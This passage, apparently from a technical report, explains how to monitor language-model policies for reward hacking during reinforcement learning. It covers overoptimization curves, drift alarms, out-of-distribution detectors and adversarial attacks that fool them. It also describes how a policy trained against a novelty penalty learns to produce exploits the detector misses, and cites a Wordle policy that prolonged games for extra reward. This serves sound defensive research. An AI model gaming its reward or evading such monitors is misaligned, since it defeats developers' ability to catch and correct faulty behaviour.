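Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but not with most of the others. The comparison somewhat understates the value of variety, because six detectors that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6% of them.

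The guard model trained on all the other failures still caught only 1.9% of the insecure code, and the original guard model with Mahalanobis distance caught 1.8%. Developers need specific checks for faults like this, such as a security scanner for code or a program that compares an assistant's report with the function's error message. They can build such a check only after someone has anticipated the fault.

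## Monitoring gradual drift during reinforcement learning

A benchmark uses fixed collections, such as photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers, so its builders know which examples are unfamiliar. During training, the policy's outputs change a little with every update, and nobody can say at which step they became unfamiliar. A detector's AUROC therefore depends on which checkpoints the tester compares. If the average novelty score rises by 0.1 standard deviations from each checkpoint to the next, the AUROC is 0.53 for neighboring checkpoints but 0.998 for checkpoints 40 apart.

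### How small steps add up

Suppose the novelty scores of the reference outputs follow a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The mean score then rises by 0.1 at each checkpoint. The developer samples 200 outputs from every checkpoint and compares their average score with the previous checkpoint's. The standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1, so a shift of 0.1 gives a z-score of about 1.

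| Checkpoints since the start | Total shift | Outputs above the original threshold | Expected z-score against the start | Expected z-score against the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.2% | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 37% | 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 95% | 40 | 1 |

Chance alone produces a z-score of 1 or more about 16% of the time, so a developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one would see nothing unusual. But after 40 checkpoints, the outputs have moved by 4 standard deviations. Resetting the threshold at every checkpoint also hides the drift, because the share of flagged outputs then stays at 1.3%.

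The table also shows that drift is easier to detect when samples are tested together. After five checkpoints, the original threshold flags about 7 out of 200 outputs instead of the usual 2, while the average of the same 200 scores is already 5 standard errors from its starting value.

Averages are less useful when only a few outputs change. If 2% of outputs score 3 standard deviations higher and the rest stay the same, the mean rises by only 0.06 standard deviations. With 2,000 outputs from each checkpoint, the expected z-score for this rise is 1.9. But about 50 outputs exceed the threshold, which is more than 6 standard deviations above the usual 20. Developers should record both the average and the share of very high scores.

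A fixed reference is not enough by itself, because once 95% of outputs exceed the threshold, the flags no longer help find anything new. A second reference can solve this if it consists of outputs from the last reviewed checkpoint and stays fixed until the next review. The first reference then measures total drift, and the second measures drift since the last review.

### The overoptimization curve

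How much drift a reward model can tolerate has to be measured. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the outputs with the gold model.

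With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution, and β fell steadily with larger proxies. They found the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0 because its slope there is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

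In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, it peaks at a d of 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79 standard deviations of the gold score. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaked at step 450, d would reach 6 at step 600, where the gain is 1.70, and 10 at step 1,000, where the gain is 0.79.

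The decline is therefore hard to detect at first. At step 600, people would have to score about 1,800 responses from each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. At step 1,000, 16 from each would be enough. The proxy's score keeps rising in the meantime, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

Developers who use KL divergence as a warning need different limits for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning produced far more divergence for the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

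### Later tests of the curve

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's comparisons and found that the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain is at most

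σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization stops helping once K passes the logarithm, so the safe divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises the logarithm by only 7%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, but log M itself fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The advice to raise the KL limit slowly doesn't depend on which is right. They tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

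A reward model's accuracy before policy training is a poor guide to how long it can be trusted. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to pick the better of two stories, then used their choices to train story-writing policies. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

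In one of these runs, which used a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would win about 15% of comparisons with the policy at its peak. It had also fallen behind a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which was rated 542.

Gao and colleagues predicted that training in k rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add β · d · log k to the gold score over the same total distance d. In the example above, covering a d of 10 in four rounds would raise the gain from 0.79 to 6.3. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. They did not add up in the best variant that Wolf and colleagues tested, because it restarted from the SFT model in every round.

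All these studies measure quality with a learned gold model. They show how a policy exploits differences between the proxy and the gold model, but they cannot reveal errors that both models share.

### Sudden changes in behavior

Smooth curves can make drift look more predictable than it is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five cases, abruptly in four of them.

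In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars instead of their average journey time. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast while passengers on the ramp were stuck. Extrapolating from the small networks' results would not have predicted this.

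The abrupt changes appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, not between checkpoints of one run. They are good evidence that a better optimizer can find a different kind of strategy, but they do not show how quickly a language model's behavior might change during training.

Because trends might give no warning, Pan and colleagues created a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy that people have found acceptable and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measure the distance between its action probabilities and the trusted policy's in the same situation. They then take the mean or range of these distances. The table gives AUROCs for two distance measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance.

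| Task and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

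Every detector's AUROC fell below 0.6 on at least one task. The precise figures are uncertain because each task has only 10 to 23 policies. The first row, for example, has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so reversing the ranking of a single pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05.

The range did much better than the mean on the epidemic task because it is sensitive to a few decisions on which the policies differ sharply. The mean dilutes these differences, as it did with the two changed words in the medical answer.

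### Unfamiliar tokens during training

A more direct measurement with language models comes from Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their reward model keeps its word-predicting output layer, which they train to predict the next token in the preference data. A token is "unsupported" if this layer gives it a probability of zero, and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token. (A language model rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the test needs a cutoff.)

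The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model replaced human judgment. As training went on, the share of unsupported responses rose. Dai and colleagues paired the policy's responses with the starting model's responses to the same prompts and checked whether the proxy reward model and the gold model ranked each pair the same way. The rankings matched for 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones.

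The difference is large, but unfamiliar tokens do not account for all the errors. These accuracies imply that unsupported responses contain only 16% of the proxy's errors when they make up 10% of all responses, and 72% when they make up 60%. The measure is therefore more useful late in training, when the policy has already moved far.

With conventional training methods, the average number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as overoptimization set in. A developer who uses this count should adjust it for length, because longer responses contain more unsupported tokens even if the policy uses them at the same rate. If one token in a thousand is unsupported, 18% of 200-token responses contain at least one, compared with 33% of 400-token responses.

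BSPO, the method Dai and colleagues proposed, lowers the estimated value of unsupported tokens during training. The count of these tokens stayed low, and the gold score kept improving at KL divergences where training with a KL penalty had already begun to fail. This supports their view that a limit on KL divergence does not match the region where the reward model is reliable.

### When an improvement sets off the alarm

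Even a sensitive drift alarm may not distinguish exploits from progress. The 2026 blog post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes tests of this using a 0.5-billion-parameter language model playing Wordle, a word-guessing game, with 156 possible words. A flawed reward gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly.

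The alarm used 2,000 games played by a trusted policy, which chose a random word 15% of the time. Each game received a weight w, the probability that the new policy would make the same guesses divided by the probability that the trusted policy would make them, including its random choices. The effective sample size, as a share of the N games, is

(Σw)² / (N · Σw²).

The first measure is 1 if the policies are identical and approaches 0 when a few games carry almost all the weight. It triggered an alarm when it fell below 0.05. The second measure was the share of the new policy's words that the trusted policy would almost never have chosen except at random.

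| Policy | Effective sample size | Rare words | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 0.64 | 5% | No |
| Trained on the flawed reward, but no exploit | 0.48 | 2% | No |
| Worse on both the flawed and the true score | 0.12 | 12% | No |
| Best harmless improver | 0.03 | 1% | Yes |
| Mild exploit | 0.00 | 16% | Yes |
| Exploit that solves more games, but slowly | 0.00 | 15% | Yes |
| Severe exploit | 0.00 | 15% | Yes |

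The alarm went off for all three exploiting policies and for the policy that improved most, but not for the degraded policy. As the number of games grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the trusted policy. So, like KL divergence, the effective sample size measures only distance from the trusted policy.

The share of rare words separated the groups better, but an eighth policy weakens the case for it. The post's author first classified this policy as an exploit, but its true score hardly changed in repeat runs. Its effective sample size was 0.00 and its share of rare words was 12%, the same share as for the degraded policy. The author also compared an exploiting policy with a harmless one at a similar distance, and none of six statistics met a preset standard for detecting exploitation specifically.

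These results come from one random seed. The exploiting policies had to be trained on a scripted player, because seven attempts at reinforcement learning ended without an exploit. In one of the seven, however, the policy started to prolong games for extra reward. The average game reached 6 turns around the 80th group of training games but fell back to 3.75 by the 100th. The final checkpoint showed no exploit, so only monitoring during the run could have found this behavior.

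Effective sample size would work even worse for long text, because small differences multiply over tokens. If each token independently has a χ² of only 0.02, a 200-token response has an effective sample size of 1/1.02^200, or about 0.02, so almost any useful training would set off the alarm.

### Alarms that come too late

A detector may rank outputs well and still raise the alarm too late. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured both ranking quality and detection delay for eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. They kept the policy fixed and introduced faults a third of the way through each episode. In the gradual-drift test, they slowly exaggerated the lander's movements over 200 steps.

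The detector with the highest AUROC on gradual drift, 0.869, took an average of 326 steps to raise an alarm, out of 334 remaining in the episode. The fastest took 81 steps, with an AUROC of 0.799. (Episodes without an alarm counted as 334 steps.) The first detector was slow because its threshold was the highest score on any held-out normal data, and scores during drift rarely exceeded it until late. A lower threshold would have triggered alarms sooner but also caused more false alarms.

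A cumulative-sum detector should suit gradual drift, because it adds up small deviations. It updates a running total g with each new measurement e:

g_new = max(0, g_old + e − v − k),

where v is the normal average and k is an allowance for chance variation. Yet its average AUROC over all nine kinds of fault was 0.495, no better than guessing, and it did not lead on gradual drift either. A running total is only as good as the measurement it adds up.

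Mittag and colleagues also found that some scores rose during normal episodes. One detector separated late steps from early ones in these episodes with an AUROC of 0.812. When they compared faulty and normal episodes at the same time step, its average AUROC on real faults was only 0.539. For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to use the same prompts for every checkpoint and rescore some reference answers each time, so that a change in the prompts or scoring software isn't mistaken for drift in the policy.

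The benchmark tests changes in the environment around a fixed policy, so its detector rankings may not apply to a language model that is itself changing. The difference between ranking and timing will still apply, because it follows from the choice of threshold.

### A monitoring routine

Developers can begin by holding out a few hundred prompts from training. They then sample a response to each prompt every 10 steps, the interval at which Raychev and colleagues evaluated their policies, and record the following.

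| What to log | Compare with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL divergence | SFT model | How far the policy has moved and how much reward it has gained |
| Average novelty score and share of very high scores | SFT model and last reviewed checkpoint | Broad drift and small groups of strange outputs |
| Unsupported tokens per 100 tokens | Preference data | Wording that the reward model has not learned from |
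| Disagreement between reward models | Last reviewed checkpoint | Exploits of one model's quirks |
| Length, repetition, refusals and citations | SFT model | Known kinds of exploit |

If the reward model is an InfoRM, its outlier share belongs in the second row. Activations are another possible source. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in activations before they appear in the final output. They appear earlier within a response, not earlier in training. The pattern differed between models, so developers would have to calibrate such a monitor for their own policy.

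The alarm should depend on the size of the shift as well as its statistical significance. With 5,000 outputs from each checkpoint, a z-score of 3 corresponds to a shift of only 0.06 standard deviations, which hardly justifies a review. A reasonable starting rule is to pause when the average novelty score is 0.5 standard deviations above that of the last reviewed checkpoint, or when the share of very high scores has doubled in a sample large enough to rule out chance. At the rate of drift in the first example, the first condition would trigger a review every 50 steps, or about nine reviews in a run of 460 steps.

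Developers should schedule some reviews even if no alarm goes off, because the degraded Wordle policy triggered no alarm and every Polynomaly detector failed in at least one case. They could limit how much the square root of the KL divergence may grow between reviews. Without a KL penalty, this quantity grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a sudden acceleration is also a reason to review sooner.

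At each review, people compare the current policy's responses with those of the last approved checkpoint on 200 randomly chosen prompts, without knowing which is which. The standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so a result below 43% is a good reason to stop. They should also compare the policy with the best earlier checkpoint, because a policy that wins 48% of comparisons with its predecessor at every review would pass each time while slowly getting worse.

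The random sample also helps find new exploits. It has a 95% chance of containing an example of any exploit that makes up 1.5% of outputs, although reviewers still have to recognize it. By comparison, *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before a run begins, defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the reward. Reviewers should also read some of the outputs with the highest rewards and novelty scores, but leave them out of the win rate because they do not represent the policy as a whole.

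If the policy passes, training continues, and developers add the responses that the reward model ranked correctly to the reference data. If it fails, developers should return to the last approved checkpoint and retrain the reward model on the new judgments before resuming training. This requires saving the policy's weights at every review. Returning to a checkpoint is safer than continuing from the failed policy because policies that overoptimized early in Wolf and colleagues' experiments did not recover.

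## When the policy is optimized against the detector

In the monitoring routine above, an alarm can end a training run or send the policy back to an earlier checkpoint. Developers can go further and subtract the novelty score from the reward. In both cases, the detector influences which policies they end up with, and this may favor policies whose outputs it wrongly scores as familiar. Image researchers have studied an extreme version of this problem by searching directly for inputs that fool a detector.

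### Confidence far from the training data

Flagging images whose highest class probability is low works only if the classifier has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a large family of classifiers, including ReLU networks, cannot have low confidence on all such inputs. ReLU networks alternate linear layers with a function that replaces negative values with zero. They divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, within which the class scores are linear functions of the input.

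The proof multiplies almost any input by a growing number α, which moves the input along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it, so with finitely many regions the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the class scores change linearly, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. If there are two classes and the gap is 0.5 · α, the classifier's confidence is 62% when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 10. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the α needed to reach the same confidence.

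Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, a CIFAR-10 classifier typically reached 99.9% confidence at a scaling factor α of about 8. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Text can't be scaled up this way, so the theorem has little bearing on reward models. The underlying problem may still apply to them, because training does little to control a network's output far from the training data.

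Hein and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training classifiers to have low confidence on noise. One method trained on ordinary noise images, and the other used adversarial training, which searches near each noise image for the image that makes the classifier most confident and trains on that. The table gives AUROCs for detectors based on the CIFAR-10 classifiers' confidence.

| Training | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence | CIFAR-100 images |
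|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.827 | 0.035 | 0.856 |
| With noise images | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.850 |
| With adversarial noise images | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.852 |

Training on ordinary noise made the detector perfect at detecting noise but gave it no protection against an attack. Adversarial training did protect it, but did not improve detection of the near shift to CIFAR-100. A detector can therefore resist an attack on one kind of unfamiliar input and still be mediocre at detecting unaltered inputs of another kind.

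### Small changes that hide unfamiliar images

Later tests started from real images and allowed only small changes to each pixel. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked 11 networks trained on three image datasets, using unfamiliar images from five sources for each dataset. They altered the images to make the classifier confidently assign them to a chosen class. Detectors that had caught close to 85% of the original images missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones.

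Classifiers with adversarial training were also vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded up to four times as often when they started from unfamiliar images instead of familiar ones, probably because the training had covered only images close to familiar ones. Adding a few altered unfamiliar images to the training data helped, even against attacks that started from images whose sources were left out of training.

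Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, altered the familiar images too, to make them look unfamiliar. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255, one level on the usual brightness scale. With CIFAR-10 as the reference data and no attack, the best standard detector missed 4% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that passed 95% of familiar ones. Under attack it missed 99%, and its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.343. Adversarial training on both kinds of image raised the AUROC under attack to 0.927 with CIFAR-10 and 0.666 with CIFAR-100. These figures are averages over six test sets, mostly far shifts such as house numbers and textures.

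The strongest near out-of-distribution detectors were also fragile. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* reports attacks on CLIP and a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The attack changed 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 per pixel and left the in-distribution images unchanged.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
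| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Highest class probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | Below 0.10 |

Mahalanobis distance was the most accurate score before the attack, but relative distance was much more robust to it, possibly because relative distance subtracts one distance from another, so a change that lowers both equally leaves the score the same. Averaging the scores of several detectors also helped, since an attack then has to lower the average rather than a single score.

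### The best robustness so far

Many newer tests let an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. Under attacks of this size, *RODEO* (2025), a method that generates artificial outliers for training, had an AUROC of 0.378 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, its AUROC was 0.830 on unaltered images but zero under attack, so every altered CIFAR-100 image scored as more familiar than every altered CIFAR-10 image.

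*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) explains why making a classifier robust doesn't make its detector robust. In a two-dimensional example, small networks were trained against attacks on familiar points, on unfamiliar points, or on both. The first network still assigned altered familiar points to the right class, but it mistook altered unfamiliar points for familiar ones. The second had the opposite weakness, and only training against both kinds of attack solved the problem.

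Their detector, HALO, uses both kinds of attack in training. The table compares it with AROS, which Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) introduced in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. The reference data are CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar data are CIFAR-100, and the limit is 8/255.

| Detector | Images altered | AUROC before | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
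| HALO | Familiar and unfamiliar | 0.834 | 0.489 |
| HALO | Unfamiliar only | 0.834 | 0.675 |
| AROS | Familiar and unfamiliar | 0.882 | 0.801 |

AROS passes an image's embedding through a layer that behaves like a physical system settling into equilibrium. Training creates separate resting points for familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, so a small disturbance should die away. When an ordinary classification loss replaced the one that enforces stability, the AUROC under attack was only 0.176. Mirzaei and Mathis also tried a stronger adaptive attack, which reduced AROS's AUROC to 0.764.

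The figure for AROS is far above the others, but it comes from its inventors' own test, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not include AROS in theirs. The two teams' results are not fully comparable. For example, Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.161 in one test and 0.319 in the other, even with the same datasets and the same limit on pixel changes.

Detectors added to an existing classifier without retraining are weaker. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes detectors that add random noise to an image 25 times, take the median novelty score, and also use how much the scores vary. When only the unfamiliar images were attacked, the paper's best CIFAR-10 detector had an average AUROC of 0.588 over six datasets, compared with 0.796 for HALO on the same six.

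Even 0.588 may be too high, because the main attacks targeted the unsmoothed score rather than the complete detector. A policy trained against a detector always optimizes against the complete detector, so the relevant test is an attack on all of it.

### How reinforcement learning differs from these attacks

In most of these tests, the attacker knows how a small change to each of an image's thousands of pixel values would affect the novelty score. A policy trained with reinforcement learning gets only one number per response, so it attacks any single input far less efficiently.

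However, attacks can succeed without that knowledge. Sehwag and colleagues also fooled a commercial content moderation service without seeing its internal workings. A policy also has many chances to learn. A run with 1,000 updates and 512 responses per update produces 512,000 scored responses, and a trick learned on one prompt can work on thousands of others, whereas an attack on images usually has to start again with each image.

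Pixel attacks must also stay within a tiny distance of the original image. A policy has no such limit and can change the content, length and format of a response. But it starts as a fluent language model, and the KL penalty discourages it from writing strange strings, so it is more likely to find exploits in ordinary language. These are hard to detect even when nothing is optimized against the detector.

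Only attacks that make unfamiliar inputs look familiar have a close equivalent in policy training, because training gives a policy no reason to make good, ordinary answers look strange. HALO's AUROC of 0.675 is therefore a better comparison than its 0.489, but none of these AUROCs predicts how a text detector would perform. Few of the detectors were robust by default, and the most resistant had usually been trained on attacks of the same kind. Developers should assume that their detector is fragile until they have trained a policy against it and measured the result.

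### How much pressure each use creates

If people only monitor the detector's score, training never rewards the policy for lowering it. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and the detector misses these exploits only if it happens to err on the same outputs. Such shared errors can still be common. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to fool only the classifier, then ran them through detectors that flagged 5% of ordinary familiar images. The detectors flagged 4% to 13% of the altered ones. The changes were tiny, so the images still counted as familiar even though the classifier got them wrong.

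*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested whether detectors could recognize images altered to fool large ImageNet classifiers. Single-signal detectors often did little better than guessing on at least one classifier, which varied by detector. Gursoy and Mansard's detector combines the size of the class scores, how close the prediction is to changing, and whether flipping or cropping the image affects that prediction. It had a better average AUROC than 15 other methods on all four classifiers and came first in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and classifier. Combining different signals helps, and a detector that relies on one can miss many errors in the model it guards, even if nobody attacks the detector itself.

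Optimization pressure against the detector increases when people use its alarms to choose runs or checkpoints. Suppose half of all runs end with an exploit that the detector flags, 10% end with one that it misses, and 40% end with neither. Discarding the flagged runs reduces the share with an exploit from 60% to 20%. But the detector misses every exploit that remains, so the lack of an alarm is no longer evidence that any one of these runs is safe.

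Discarding a run doesn't teach the policy to evade the detector, but doing so repeatedly can have a similar effect. If a developer keeps restarting training from the same checkpoint until no alarm goes off, training will eventually produce an exploit that the detector misses. This is another reason to retrain the reward model before resuming.

A penalty in the reward creates the most pressure, since every response then teaches the policy what lowers the novelty score. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

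π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) − γ · d(x, y))/β),

where d is the novelty score and γ sets the strength of the novelty penalty. In the invented example below, β is 0.5, and γ is either 0 or 1. Rewards and novelty scores are relative to those of an ordinary answer.

| Output | Reward | Novelty | Share under the SFT model | Share after training, no novelty penalty | Share after training, with novelty penalty |
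|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0 | 0 | 98.9% | 18% | 71% |
| Exploit that the detector notices | 3 | 4 | 1% | 74% | 0.1% |
| Exploit that the detector misses | 3 | 0 | 0.1% | 7% | 29% |

The novelty penalty reduces the share of outputs that are exploits from 82% to 29%. But the detector's recall falls from 91% to 0.3%, because the exploits it could detect have nearly disappeared. If a developer had used the detector only for monitoring, it would have flagged 74% of outputs, and the developer could have stopped the run much earlier. With the penalty, the detector flags almost nothing, even though more than a quarter of outputs are exploits.

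Stronger optimization removes the benefit of the novelty penalty. If β is 0.25 instead of 0.5, exploits that the detector misses make up 99% of outputs. How long a penalty helps therefore depends on how rare such exploits are at the start and how strongly the policy is optimized.

### Evidence that penalties help

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a novelty penalty on best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features for typical responses from a 3-billion-parameter language model. The network predicts these features well for responses like those it trained on and badly for unusual ones, so the size of its error can act as a novelty score. They then selected the response with the highest value of

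reward − λ · prediction error.

The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct when the language model wrote 512 answers per question. The small network had trained only on responses to school math problems.

| Selected by | School math | Harder math | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Low novelty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
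| Reward with novelty penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three sets of questions. On school math, it raised accuracy above the 79.3% peak that the reward alone had reached with fewer samples, so it did more than undo the damage from overoptimization. The choice of features also mattered. When Yu and colleagues predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9%.

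Ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked almost as well on school math and better on the other two sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the influence of a poor reward model. This result may not hold for tasks where the best answers are unusual.

The experiment also put limited pressure on the detector. The language model never trained on the penalized score, so it could not learn to lower it. The earlier formula gives a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats for choosing the best of 512 responses, and reinforcement learning often produces a much larger divergence.

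The evidence from reinforcement learning is more relevant. InfoRM's distance penalty improved policies according to GPT-4. With BSPO's penalty on unsupported tokens, quality kept improving at KL divergences where ordinary training had begun to fail. In both cases, a separate judge measured the improvement, so a policy that had only learned to fool the detector would not have scored well. However, better average quality does not show that the detector can still find the remaining exploits.

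### The argument that a penalized detector becomes a second proxy

One argument against penalties is that if a policy can exploit r because r is a learned approximation, it can exploit r − γ · d for the same reason. The reward r predicts what people would like, and d predicts whether r is reliable. Both predictions have errors, and optimization favors responses on which those errors raise the total.

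A penalty can still help, because an exploit now has to cause errors in both the reward model and the detector. If those errors are mostly independent, few responses will cause both. Suppose 1% of the SFT model's responses exploit the reward model and the detector misses a tenth of those. Then, as in the example above, only 0.1% of responses are unpenalized exploits that training can reinforce. A detector that uses the reward model's own embeddings may miss half of the exploits, and the penalty will then help much less.

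The KL penalty is less vulnerable to exploitation than a learned novelty detector because it uses exact probabilities from the policy and the SFT model. A policy can lower a learned novelty score by exploiting the detector's mistakes instead of writing more familiar text, but it can lower its true KL divergence only by becoming more like the SFT model, which doesn't guarantee good answers.

The positive results and the second-proxy argument can therefore both be right. Penalties have improved quality under the amounts of optimization that researchers have tried. If the argument is right, the improvement will eventually stop as optimization increases, and the detector will become a poor alarm even before then. The failure of the alarm has more immediate consequences, because a developer may use the same detector as both penalty and alarm.

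### An experiment with a withheld detector

Testing this would require at least two detectors. Researchers would train one group of policies with the first detector's score as a penalty and another group with no novelty penalty. They would not use the second detector in training or in any decision about when to stop, which settings to use or which checkpoints to select. The two detectors should use different base models and different kinds of score. Before training, researchers should check that the detectors tend to miss different exploits.

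The researchers also need a way to identify exploits without relying on either detector. Math problems with known answers would make this easy, since a wrong answer with a high reward counts as an exploit. A second test on open-ended questions would need human judges. The runs should continue well beyond the point where quality peaks. The researchers should also compare the groups at equal KL divergence, so that the penalty doesn't look good only because it slowed the policy down.

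The main measure would be each detector's recall at a fixed false positive rate, alongside the overall share of exploits. The table shows how to interpret changes relative to the policies without the penalty.

| Share of exploits | Recall of the penalized detector | Recall of the withheld detector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The penalty works and the detector is still a useful alarm |
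| Falls | Falls | Falls | The penalty removed conspicuous exploits and left subtle ones |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | The penalty helps, but the remaining exploits rely on the penalized detector's own errors |
| Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | The policy replaced exploits that the penalized detector noticed with ones that it misses |

The withheld detector is essential because a fall in the penalized detector's recall could mean either that the remaining exploits are hard for any detector or that the policy has learned this detector's weaknesses. Two hundred exploits from each group would be enough to detect a fall in recall from 60% to 40%, which is about four standard errors. The researchers should repeat the runs with several random seeds and penalty strengths, because a single policy might find an unusual exploit by chance.

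Until someone runs such an experiment, developers who use a novelty penalty should monitor the policy with a second detector that is not used in the penalty. They can also train a separate test policy to achieve high reward and low novelty, have people judge its outputs, and add the exploits to the training data of the penalty's detector. This is the closest equivalent to the adversarial training that helped image detectors. The second detector becomes less independent each time developers discard a policy because of its alarms, so they should continue to review random samples of outputs that neither detector flags.
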